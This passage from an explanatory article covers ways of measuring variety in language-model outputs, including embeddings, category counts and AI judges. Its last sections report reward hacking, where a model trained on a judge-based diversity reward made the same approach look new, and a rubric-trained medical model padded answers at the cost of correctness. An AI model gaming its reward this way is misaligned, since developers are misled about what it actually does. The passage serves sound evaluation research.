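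The kettlebell and the jump rope do have a lot in common, though. On Deng and colleagues' three dimensions, they would probably differ only in fitness goal, strength or endurance. The examples also don't show how often embeddings mislead. When Deng and colleagues applied two published embedding measures to the same samples of ideas, only one exaggerated the gap between people and GPT-4o. Relative to the normal variation between samples, the gap was 16.4 on that measure, compared with 4.6 on the other embedding measure and 5.0 to 6.8 on three category-based measures.

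Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, found similar errors in mathematics. People with engineering-related degrees judged whether each of 80 pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. Embedding distance and a measure of word overlap both rated some pairs with the same approach as different and some pairs with different approaches as similar. One reason is that correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text, such as the restated conditions, whatever approach they use. Light rewording, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, could also push two solutions with the same approach further apart than two with different approaches.

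Existing measures could usually distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two from three, or three from four. Decent replies to a request that gives only a number and to one that lists categories will both contain several kinds of item, so they are hard to compare using these measures.

The result can also depend on the embedding model. *emb-diversity* (2026), a paper on a tool for such measurements, compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The average distance was nearly the same for people (0.825) and models (0.824) with an embedding of meaning, but much larger for people (0.348) than for models (0.089) with an embedding of style.

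A simple way to test a measure of variety is to give it differences that shouldn't raise the score. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) gives two examples, shuffling the words of a sentence and adding nonsense words. The comment about Tokyo is a test of the same kind, and the character counts fail it.

An average can also hide a duplicate, so Ibrahim and colleagues measured each item's distance to its nearest neighbour as well. In the right column of dates, the ordinary date and the time-zone entry are identical once the comment is removed, so that distance is zero for both.

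### Asking a judge about each pair

A judge who knows the task can ignore differences in wording and decide whether a user would gain anything from seeing both items. Jain and colleagues tested how well AI judges do this. Twenty-two annotators, in two groups of 11, each labelled the same 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as "same" or "different". One group decided for themselves what counted as a meaningful difference, while the other read a definition suited to each task. Three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet) received the same definitions.

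The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the pairs matched the annotators' labels, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Measure | No definition, majority vote | No definition, average vote | With definition, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges with definitions | 0.90–0.94 | 0.81–0.85 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Difference in vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
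| *NoveltyBench* classifier | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Scoring against the majority vote favors the judges, because their answers are also yes or no, while a distance can take any value. Even if every "different" pair had a larger distance than every "same" pair, the distances would score at most about 0.87, unless many were tied. Averaging the votes removes this advantage, but the judges still led embeddings by about as much. Their lead was much smaller, 0.03 to 0.08, against the majority vote of the annotators who had read the definitions.

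The study is also small, with 105 pairs from only 35 prompts. Each of the seven kinds of task had 15 pairs, so a perfect score on one kind means little. The judges did worst on creative writing, where their correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, compared with 0.79 for embeddings. The annotators also agreed with one another least on those pairs. Jain and colleagues left out mathematics because several annotators couldn't follow the solutions. Lee and colleagues partly fill that gap. GPT-5.2 matched their reference labels on 85% of pairs, while two human annotators agreed on 80%.

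Judges can also confuse variety with quality. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories on both. One method scored relatively lower for diversity in these ratings than on the automatic measure, possibly because people hesitate to call a set diverse when the stories are poor. Removing invalid items before judging variety is safer.

To turn pairwise verdicts into a count, Jain and colleagues link every pair that the judge calls the same, then count the separate groups. One lenient verdict can therefore put clearly different items in the same group. For example, if a judge calls 2025-02-28 the same as 2024-02-28, and 2024-02-28 the same as 2024-02-29, all three end up in one group, even if the judge says that the first and last differ.

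Six inputs form 15 pairs. If all six are different and the judge wrongly calls 5% of pairs the same, the chance of at least one wrong merger is 1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%, assuming the errors are independent. The programmer should read every "same" verdict before removing an input. A thousand items form 499,500 pairs. For large sets, it is more practical to have the judge sort items into groups, as Lee and colleagues did, or to use embeddings to find likely duplicates and send only those to the judge.

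### Scoring a set with its own list

In the example, requiring an item from each category was almost guaranteed to produce the higher category count, because the programmer counted the same five categories that the request had named. Having someone relabel the items without seeing their intended categories would catch items that don't belong, but it wouldn't remove this advantage.

The count also leaves out differences that aren't on the list. The inputs 1900-03-01 and 1969-12-31 add nothing to the left column's score because both fall under "ordinary date".

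One remedy is a second list written by someone who hasn't seen the first. Suppose a colleague reads old bug reports and lists six kinds of trouble: century years, dates before 1970, 29 February in an ordinary year, dates in another format, the last supported date, and blank or null values. The left column covers the first three and the right column covers only the fourth and fifth, so this list reverses the earlier result. Neither column includes a blank or null value, a gap the original list could not have shown.

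*Shieldstral* (2026) describes this precaution for a model trained on categories of harmful content. Its developers designed the training and evaluation lists independently, with different names, groupings and levels of detail. The training list has 15 narrow categories related to hate, while the evaluation list has four. Different names alone wouldn't expose an omission, because two lists can divide the same content differently. Ten of the 12 broad evaluation categories have a loose counterpart in the training list. The other two are the best test of whether the model can handle content its training list left out.

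A list of categories used for scoring can also be incomplete. Deng and colleagues started with 21 categories that a model had condensed from its own labels for the ideas. When they reviewed the list, they found that it had no category for some common kinds of idea, including products whose main appeal was fun, so they revised it to 28 categories before running the analysis. With the original list, a set full of games would have received no credit for them.

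Another remedy is to compare the model's set with a reference set written by people. The ideas from 99 people covered all 28 final categories, while those from 99 plain GPT-4o sessions covered 23. The comparison shows which kinds of idea the model left out and how many. Davidson and colleagues also measure category coverage, because they find embedding distance too coarse to show how to improve a set. The reference set should come from people who know the task and haven't seen the model's reply.

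### When the score becomes a reward

A measure that works well on finished sets can fail once developers train a model to score highly on it. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including outputs that score higher than they should.

Lee and colleagues tried this with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on mathematics problems. A judge model grouped each problem's correct solutions by approach, and each solution earned a reward that depended on the number n of solutions in its group:

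reward = 1/√n

If the judge puts all 16 solutions in one group, each earns 0.25, for a total of 4. If it sorts them into four groups of four, each earns 0.5, for a total of 8. The model can get the higher total by finding new approaches or by making the same approach look new to the judge.

The researchers then counted the different approaches in sets of 16 correct solutions. They did this with both the judge that had set the rewards and GPT-5.2, which had not been used in training.

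| Qwen2.5-3B | Approaches, training judge | Approaches, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Trained for correct answers only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Trained with the diversity reward as well | 1.66 | 1.43 |

Variety fell by 18% from its starting level according to the training judge, but by 38% according to GPT-5.2. By GPT-5.2's count, the model trained for variety was less varied at the end than the one trained only to be correct. Lee and colleagues tested judge rewards on only one size of model, so larger models may behave differently.

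Rewarding varied wording didn't preserve the variety of approaches either. GPT-5.2 counted an average of 1.52 approaches when the same small model was trained with such a reward, compared with 1.79 when it was trained for correct answers only. About 81% of the method's increase in textual variety came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach.

Checklists have a similar weakness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, each with its own checklist of what a good answer should contain. One model checked the answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models compared the original and trained versions afterwards. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the checklists, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

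After training, the model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues think this imbalance may explain the declines, but they didn't train on a more balanced checklist to test this.

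A reward for filling every category would have the same imbalance, because it would depend only on whether each category has an entry. A better rule would also subtract marks for duplicates and for items that don't belong in their category.

The quality of the checker also matters. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, the weaker checker, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited checklist items early in training and 65% at the end. With the stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Many of the errors resembled category stretching, such as crediting a related but different concept.

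*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing checklists before training starts. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random part of the checklist at each training step so that the model never trains twice on exactly the same one. This makes a particular weakness harder to exploit, but it can't supply a missing category, so the date list would still never reward a null value.

Developers also need a score that isn't used in training, so that they know when to stop. In the run with the weaker checker, the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a decline that the training score did not show.

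Choosing the best of many replies creates a milder version of the same problem. A programmer who generates 50 sets of dates and keeps the one with the highest average distance may end up with the set with the longest comments. The programmer should check the chosen set with a measure that wasn't used to choose it, and read the six inputs.
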